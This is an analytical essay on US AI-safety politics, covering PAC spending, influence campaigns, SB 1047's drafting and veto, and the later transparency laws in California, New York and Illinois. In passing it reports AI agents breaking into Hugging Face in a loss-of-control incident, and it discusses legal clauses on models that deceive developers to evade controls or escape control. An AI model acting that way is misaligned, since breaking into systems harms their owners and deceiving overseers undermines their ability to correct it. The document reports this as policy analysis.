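After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported higher final spending totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own account, over $63 million for Public First.

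Neither side has been fully open about its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a nonprofit that need not name its donors, and noted that Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors. But Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that almost certainly has undisclosed donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

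The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and the other side spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary by 39 per cent to 35. The victory hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

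Yandle's theory also applies to these donors. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, a working paper from George Washington University, extends it to deregulation and finds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically between administrations. On AI, the Baptists are libertarians who oppose state laws on principle, and the bootleggers are venture capitalists whose companies would otherwise have to obey those laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts both networks' donors as one industry and puts their contributions at over $180 million.

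### Following the accounts

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the AI industry was "gambling with our lives". Each side then tried to show that the other's reaction was artificial.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an investigation for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets through keyword searches and sorted them into nine lines of attack on safety advocates. All nine became more common immediately after Coxon's post. Many of the busiest accounts had links to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or the Alliance for the Future, which Chau had directed.

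Tyler Johnston is not a neutral investigator. NonZero (2026) identifies him with The Midas Project, which Obsolete calls an industry watchdog. It is also unclear who finances Model Republic. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties. He searched for people making these attacks, so his results can't show what share of all critics have such ties. The sudden rise in criticism also followed a post with more than 170 million views, so it could have happened without a coordinator.

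Townhall's evidence against Coxon has similar faults. The column reports that the first three accounts to amplify him belonged to people whose groups received money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. It also reports that 76 per cent of a sample of accounts reposting him were foreign, but that is about what one would expect, since most of the platform's users live outside the United States.

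Payments are better evidence than patterns of posting. Obsolete describes how marketing agencies acting for Build American AI offered influencers deals, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Those videos would be advertising even if the influencers believed the message.

### What a motive proves

If Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous, because warnings help its business, then its warnings would carry no information, and people should go back to whatever they believed before hearing them. That wouldn't make AI any safer or affect evidence from other sources. For example, Hugging Face itself reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into it, so people can believe this without trusting Anthropic.

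Proving someone's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't show whether the rule is good. A law requiring smoke alarms may save many lives even though the companies that make them profit from it. Someone with no financial interest can propose a law that does only harm. In Yandle's example, the bootlegger's profits don't show whether closing the bars on Sunday reduces drunkenness.

Motives are more useful for predicting where a law might go wrong. If the smoke alarm company helps to write the law, legislators should check whether it requires any working alarm or only the company's patented design. When Anthropic helps to write an AI law, they should check who appoints the evaluators, whether small developers are exempt, and whether compliance protects a company from lawsuits. When Leading the Future's donors offer a federal law to replace state laws, legislators should check whether it would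 require those donors to change anything they do.

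## Libertarian think tanks against California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Libertarian critics said it would kill open AI research and could send programmers to prison, while supporters called it light regulation. Legislators rewrote much of the bill between February and August 2024, so several criticisms that were accurate for the first version no longer applied to the last.

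Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors came from the AI safety movement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, they were the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics and startups.

Dean Ball became the bill's most persistent libertarian critic. He was at the Hoover Institution when the fight over it began and at the Mercatus Center when it ended. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", and called Wiener an "avowed statist". The label fits Wiener awkwardly, since he is best known for making it easier to build homes, work that Ball admired.

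### What the bill required

The version that legislators passed in late August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) became responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

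- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

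Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer had to explain in the protocol how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down, and then publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test the model for the risk of critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not retaliate against whistleblowers.

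The bill did not require an official to approve a model. California's attorney general would enforce it in civil court, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill Wiener introduced on 7 February, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was considerably harsher:

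| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance at any cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or accept further duties | Take "reasonable care" against critical harm |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody or control | Models and derivatives the developer controls |
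| Lying about safety | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, which could issue standards and charge fees | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a narrower role |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform price lists | No such rule |

Several of these changes came in the final amendments, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to 19 and 22 August. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) considers another of these amendments the most significant. At Anthropic's request, legislators stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices until critical harm had happened or was imminent. The bill's text is a little less generous to developers, since it ties the large penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat but lists court injunctions without this condition.

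### Regulating models instead of misuse

The R Street Institute objected on principle, arguing in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, published the day after the veto, that government should regulate what AI systems do in the real world rather than "bottle up underlying system capabilities". It preferred to rely on lawsuits and on agencies that already deal with AI in aircraft, medicine and cars. *Block SB 1047*, published in Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, made a cruder version of the argument, claiming that the bill was designed to harm AI research itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

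R Street described the bill's structure correctly. Developers' duties started before training, whatever they planned to do with the model, and no amendment changed that. R Street's phrase "war on computation" was wrong, because the bill did not limit anyone's computing power.

One of R Street's own examples, the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, is stricter than anything in SB 1047. R Street's alternative also leaves a gap, because an agency that checks medicines or cars has no responsibility for a general-purpose model that helps a stranger attack a power grid. Scott Alexander asked what would happen if al-Qaeda fine-tuned a Meta model for terrorism, and whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi similarly objected that nobody can enforce rules about use on the users of an unsafe system. Rules on misuse work well for a bank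 or hospital that could lose its licence, but SB 1047 was mainly about people who would ignore such rules.

### Open models and other people's crimes

In February, Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". By August he expected a "gradual death" for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter because their developers publish the trained parameters. He reasoned that developers would be liable for major crimes that strangers committed with their models.

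The first version of the bill gave him good grounds for his criticism. A developer had to consider abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified its model. Unless the developer could certify the model as safe, it also had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from making a derivative of the model that caused critical harm. It is hard to see what steps would work once the model's parameters are public.

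The fine-tuning threshold partly addressed this by making whoever paid for an expensive modification responsible for it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener cited the threshold as a response to the open-source community. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheap modifications, which are the bigger problem. According to Brookings, a committed person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court might therefore have decided that reasonable care meant not publishing a dangerous model.

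Ball was right that the bill would have made it riskier to publish the most powerful models, but wrong to suggest that a stranger's crime would be enough to make the developer liable. The attorney general would also have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties. NetChoice, a technology trade association, went further, complaining that the bill held "developers—not criminals—liable for misuse". But the bill would have left every other law in force, including those that apply to the criminals.

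Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot switch off a model they have given away. Alexander's post treats this as false, but Brookings is more careful. A June amendment had limited the rule to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but still applied it to "a covered model" without that qualification, so Li's reading was possible when she wrote. The August amendments added the same qualification for covered models.

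One part of the shutdown rule still applied to open models. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company had to be able to cut that customer off, regardless of who had made the model the customer was running.

### Proof of safety and the threat of prison

In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), an April email that Tyler Cowen published, Ball wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. In *The California Approach*, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, referred to an assurance that there was "zero possibility" of such a capability.

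The February text did set a standard that was very difficult to meet. To escape most of the duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, and had to consider this before training. Ball pointed out that developers can predict a model's benchmark scores, but not everything it will be able to do.

He also had GPT-4 write a message that appeared to come from the IT director of a wastewater plant, asking employees to reset their passwords. A hacker could add a malicious link and send it. To know whether such a message could lead to a disaster, the developer would have to know how well every plant in the country protects itself.

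"Guarantee" and "zero possibility" were still exaggerations. The bill's text used the word "reasonably", and a developer who could not certify a model could train it anyway by following the safety rules. An intermediate version required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final standard, reasonable care, is centuries old and used in negligence cases. A disaster would not by itself have proved that a developer had failed to meet it. Ball's phishing email would probably not have counted either, since a hacker can get help with an email almost anywhere.

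The claims about prison were wrong from the start. Ball wrote in February that a developer "who is wrong about their model's safety would be guilty of a felony". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Under the February text, developers who had been unreasonably confident in a model would have had to carry out the safety duties they had skipped.

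Under early versions of SB 1047, someone who lied to the state about a model could in theory have gone to prison, and Brookings mentions warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse this provision. The bill that reached the governor included only civil penalties for developers.

### One state's rule for the whole country

R Street complained that California would be free to regulate any AI company in America. Ball called this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", in which European rules spread abroad because software companies prefer to sell the same product everywhere.

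The think tanks were right that the bill would reach beyond California, and no amendment fixed this. The bill defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model, without saying where. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it would have set a de facto national standard. Texans would have lived with the results without being able to vote against the legislators responsible.

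Wiener hardly denied it. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he said he would support a federal law, but that Congress had always been slow to regulate technology and California had to lead in the meantime. The bill also did not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have ended California's influence by agreeing on its own rule.

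### How light the regulation was

Wiener defended the bill as "light-touch" mainly by arguing that its cost thresholds spared most startups. That was not true of the February version. Ball had noticed that it covered any model that performed about as well as the largest ones, however little computing power its training took. He wrote that almost every week a new open-source model matched or beat GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its parameters. Brookings overlooks the performance clause when it says the original definition depended only on computing power. Andreessen Horowitz later overstated the amended bill's reach by claiming that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

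The $100 million threshold would also have made the law narrower over time. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, explains that a given model becomes less likely to reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper. At the rate Belrose cited in the pause debate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $50 million two and a half years later and be exempt. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar figure, which rose with inflation. Libertarians often warn that modest rules spread to ever smaller firms, but extending this law to them would have required a new vote by the legislature.

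Brookings adds that ordinary liability law already expects AI developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 largely spelled out what that means. The bill was much lighter than the licensing many safety advocates wanted in 2023. But it was heavier than a transparency-only bill, which makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents. SB 1047 also required audits and forbade some releases.

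It was also odd to accuse SB 1047's supporters of hating technology, since Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin both praised the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Alexander used stock prices to test whether the bill would have devastated the industry. The day before the governor vetoed it, prediction markets gave it a 33 per cent chance of becoming law. After the veto, four large AI-related stocks rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. If investors had expected the law to cost these companies 30 per cent of their value, the shares should have risen by around 10 per cent. An expected cost of 3 per cent would have produced a rise of about 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. The test is therefore evidence against devastation, but it cannot rule out a moderate cost, and it provides little evidence about the effect on people who give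 their models away.

### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power rather than the risks they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

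R Street quoted the veto message with approval, but Newsom agreed with libertarians less than his veto suggests. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His worry about small models is, if anything, a reason to regulate more companies. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) reports that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. He also asked three experts, including Li, to analyse the risks of frontier models.

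Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely thought the bill should have covered small models, and he blamed the veto on Newsom's debts to wealthy donors. He dismissed the reasoning too quickly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* quotes a 2024 industry letter warning that a computing threshold "may not adequately capture the capabilities or risks" of future models. But Newsom did not explain in his message why a law that missed some dangerous models was worse than no law. The February version had covered cheaper models with similar abilities, and legislators had removed that clause after critics objected.

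### The lessons each side drew

Ball softened considerably after the veto. In an essay that Alexander quotes at length, he called the AI safety movement a "long-term friend" of people who want technological progress, and described its members as mostly techno-optimists who distrust massive state intervention. Weeks earlier, he had called their community an echo chamber. He suggested breaking the bill into pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency, and trying to agree on one of them. He feared that safety advocates would instead join unions and campaigners against misinformation in a general movement against AI.

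Chau announced a draft federal law, written with Ball and a third author, in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. It would stop states from passing bills like SB 1047. R Street expected the next fight to be over laws against algorithmic discrimination, like the one Colorado had passed in May, and thought such laws raised many of the same problems.

Safety advocates learned that public support was not enough to win. Opponents had circulated a poll with heavily loaded wording, but when the two sides agreed on fair wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Alexander concluded that opponents had won because they had spent decades building political influence. The dispute also hardened divisions among people who cared about the risks. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said the bill had become a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community.

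Alexander was tempted by the alliance Ball feared. Socialist magazines had covered the bill more fairly than he expected, and he thought safety advocates should take whichever deal was better. He saw little point in offering more concessions, because supporters had already weakened the bill and the large companies kept fighting it. He borrowed a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and thought Ball needed to show that any of the bill's opponents would accept a weaker version.

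## Split libertarian verdicts on transparency bills after 2024

After the veto of SB 1047, Ball suggested breaking the bill into pieces and trying to agree on one of them. Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, came close to that. It kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and dropped the rule against releasing dangerous models. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Most libertarians had opposed SB 1047, but they disagreed about SB 53 and about what should follow it in New York, Illinois and Congress.

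### What the three laws require

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it will respond, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

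The law requires companies to follow their own plans but doesn't specify which tests to run. They may change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was tougher than California's SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to the California law. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require largely the same safety plans. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. Both require a warning within 24 hours if lives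 are in imminent danger.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
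|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

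None of these laws lets an official examine a model and block its release, as a licensing rule would. New York's law comes closest, because it bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the safety of its models, so filing it is more like registering a business than getting a model licensed.

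The laws also leave a lot out. A company could probably have stayed silent about the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of 2026, without breaking California's law. LawAI doubted that the breach was reportable, and the law's definition of a reportable incident helps explain why. A loss of control counts only if somebody is injured or killed, and nobody was. Another clause covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

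### Ball's exception

Ball writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He would reject laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and misinformation, taxes meant to protect jobs, and any pause in AI development. His one exception is the state's management of catastrophic risk, by which he means people using AI to do enormous damage, for instance by attacking hospitals or power plants. He remains sceptical that AI itself will want to kill anyone.

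Ball argues that catastrophes are very bad and that defending people against them is one of the main purposes of a state. He adds that markets give companies too little reason to prevent them, the same externality argument that Soares made for apocalypse insurance. In Ball's example, a criminal uses an Anthropic model to cause $5 trillion of damage, but the company is worth only $800 billion, so the victims could recover at most 16 per cent of their losses.

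Ball suspects the last reason matters most. He thinks national security officials will inevitably try to control any AI that people could use as a weapon, and may keep it from the public altogether. In his view, libertarians who deny the danger only delay government control and will have no influence over its terms. He would rather define a narrow role for the state now, with private institutions between officials and AI companies.

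This is a shrewd argument about tactics, but it depends on institutions that can resist the officials they deal with. A government determined to monopolise AI might ignore a private body, or use it to find out what the companies have. Ball quotes Cowen's hope for "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control but not too much, though many libertarians would object to making interference perpetual.

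Ball's exception is also narrower than SB 53, because the law covers AI that escapes control as well as misuse by people. In 2025 he put the chance that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September at about 75 per cent, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom did so, but Ball's forecast was not an endorsement of the bill.

### Chilson, Thierer and the think tanks

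Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute considered SB 53 "certainly" less onerous than SB 1047 and still opposed it. In *More on SB 53*, which he published before the bill passed, he wrote that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size. He raised several objections to the drafting:

- A stranger might modify an open model, and the original developer might then have to update its public report on a version it had never seen. This seems unlikely under the final text, which ties the report to a developer's own release of a model, but one more sentence would have settled it.
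- The law could become a "layoff shield". An employee who claims retaliation needs only "reasonable cause" to get a temporary court order, and the company cannot suspend the order while it appeals.
- The revenue threshold makes little sense as a safety measure, because a powerful model is no safer when a small company trains it.

The objection about layoffs has some force. SB 53 lets a company dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct despite such an order, but a layoff isn't a response to misconduct. The effect should still be small, because the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Chilson is also right about the threshold. Legislators chose it to protect startups, a goal libertarians share, and so it exempts some risky models.

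Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected mainly to states making the rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier AI companies and models. He told a House subcommittee, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. But he said Congress could consider "light-touch" rules, including new transparency requirements. He could therefore accept much of what SB 53 requires if Congress required it.

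R Street, TechFreedom and several industry associations signed a letter opposing an early draft of the RAISE Act, and Chilson signed as an individual. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected to annual audits, liability for other people's misuse and fines linked to a company's spending on computing. It also asked why the bill exempted a university computing project if AI models were so dangerous. The final law kept the academic exemption but dropped the audits and cut the fines to a tenth of their original size, so the letter is a poor guide to what R Street should think of it.

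The Reason Foundation, the libertarian think tank that publishes *Reason*, was much friendlier to California's law. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than pre-release approval, and called it a better first step than SB 1047. It also warned that companies might file quarterly summaries even when nothing had changed, burying useful information in routine paperwork.

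The cost of the paperwork is probably modest. A researcher at the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate how long it would take to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that comes to between $214,000 and $562,000, or at most about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company just over the threshold. This is a weak method, but even if the estimates were five times too low, the cost would stay below 1 per cent.

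### Whether disclosure is compelled speech

Some opponents object to compulsory disclosure regardless of its cost. *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, by the trade association NetChoice, opposed the bill partly because it "compels speech". The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and that protection extends to companies.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome depends heavily on which of three tests a judge applies:

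- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- An intermediate test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly serve a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass it.

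Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient test. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and xAI appealed his ruling.

SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because a risk assessment requires more judgement than a list of data sources. The appeals court that will hear xAI's case previously blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because it forced them to "opine" on what was harmful. A company could make the same objection to publishing its views on AI catastrophe. The requirement to publish safety plans is easier to defend, because each company describes its own approach in its own words, and the same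 court has suggested that states may require companies to disclose policies they already have.

Akerman, a law firm, compares Illinois's approach to securities law, which makes companies inform investors but doesn't have officials judge whether the shares are worth buying. Libertarians who accept that kind of disclosure will find it hard to reject Illinois's version on principle, unless they think disclosing speculation about catastrophe differs from disclosing a company's accounts. For those who do reject it, Thierer's solution is also a problem, because the First Amendment binds Congress and a federal transparency rule would raise the same objection.

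### One federal rule or many state rules

Thierer warned of a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws, with more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. Even Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to override laws like the AI discrimination law he had signed.

State laws on frontier AI have so far not become a patchwork. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in February 2026 that California's and New York's laws had converged so closely that developers did not yet face the extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Illinois used the same $500 million threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three laws together as "essentially a national framework". Thierer's figure of 1,000 bills includes subjects from chatbots to pricing, where state laws differ much more.

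Convergence strengthens Ball's old complaint about the "Sacramento Effect". Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, make the same complaint about several large Democratic states. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so no large developer can easily avoid them. Thierer's testimony quotes a 1997 article on internet regulation from Cato's journal, in which the law professor Dan Burk pointed out that federalism suffers when companies everywhere follow the strictest state's rule, because a state that wants a lighter rule can't really try one.

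One strict state is enough to create that problem. If each of the 50 states independently had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of passing a stricter AI law in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 per cent. Preemption would remove this risk, but it would also give the federal government all the power over AI. A future Congress could then impose a licensing agency on the whole country.

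This is the federalist case against preemption, which appeals to libertarians who trust the federal government even less than California's. The Reason Foundation's article partly supports it. The article also raises the risk of a patchwork of state laws, but suggests that states avoid one by sharing definitions based on national and international standards, and it treats California's law as an experiment from which others can learn. Omaar (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, took almost the opposite view for the Center for Data Innovation, which is not a libertarian group. She wrote that SB 53 would have been "imperfect but genuine progress" as a federal law but did more harm than good as a state law.

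In 2025, the House put a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into its main budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would also have bound cities and counties. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. Wiener compared the campaign for preemption to *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

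In December 2025, Trump tried another route, an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money from states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The order also gives the Federal Trade Commission a part in challenging state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following summer.

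Congress had still not overridden any of the three laws when Pritzker signed the Illinois one. Some members of the House want a federal law with its own disclosure rules, and the bipartisan AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on training data. New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes first. SB 53, Wiener's law, does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The law itself preempts any city or county rules in California on the same risks.

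### Whether disclosure leads to control

Many opponents of transparency laws expect them to grow. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* recalls an earlier California law that led to long court battles and helped choke off housing. This happened with California's environmental review law of 1970, which was widely understood to cover only public works until the state's supreme court ruled in 1972 that it also covered private projects needing a permit. Neighbours have used it ever since to sue developers. SB 53 largely prevents this kind of growth, because private citizens can't sue to enforce its safety rules. Any expansion will probably have to come from legislators.

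Chilson made more precise, testable predictions. He expected the exemption for small companies to "narrow or vanish" as soon as politicians had the will, and pointed to a passage in the bill saying that smaller companies' models may one day need "additional legislation". He also predicted that California would try to regulate large companies that customise someone else's model.

The first year's evidence on the exemption goes against him. California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53, New York adopted the same figure in place of a broader test based on computing power, and Illinois kept it. But a year is a short time, and he did not give a date.

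From SB 1047 to the final RAISE Act, each major law or bill ended up weaker than its authors had intended. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators cut SB 53's independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. New York's RAISE Act had forbidden companies to deploy models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Hochul's amendments removed this ban, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions had also included outside audits and whistleblower protection.

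Illinois then restored the audits that California and New York had dropped. This is the best evidence for the slippery-slope argument, since compulsory audits came only nine months after the first disclosure law. Supporters of regulation had been open about wanting more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) called SB 53 a "first step" and complained that the state had no systematic way to check compliance. It quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". In the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a supporter likewise hoped that future legislation would build on it.

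But an audit is far from official control. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that Illinois's auditors check whether a company has met its own standards. They cannot say that those standards are too low. A company that promises little will therefore pass more easily, which gives every company a reason to write a vaguer plan. If that happens, supporters will ask the state to set minimum standards, and the state will then be deciding what counts as safe, which would be a much bigger step towards licensing than the audit itself.

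Two California bills would expand auditing without making it compulsory for AI companies. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers who chose certification some protection in lawsuits. These bodies resemble the private institutions that Ball wants, so a libertarian could support the bill as an alternative to a regulator. But once the bodies existed, a later legislature could make certification compulsory, and the attorney general would already decide who may certify.

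AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would instead make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that other California laws require. The bill does not order any AI company to have an audit, but it would help to establish what Frazier and Thierer call a "cottage industry" of AI auditors. These auditors would be the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, because they would profit from every new audit requirement and could lobby for more.

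Both bills therefore make heavier rules easier to adopt later, though this doesn't mean anyone will adopt them. Opponents of the slippery-slope argument can reply that the same auditors could make heavier rules unnecessary. If the auditors' reports reassure the public, politicians will have less reason to create a licensing agency.

The Reason Foundation warns that legislators may reach for "heavier tools" if companies' reports turn into routine forms, so it suggests that a weak transparency law could lead to more regulation than a successful one. Thierer's supporters might answer that the state should then repeal the law, but after a serious accident, politicians would be more likely to replace it with a strong one.

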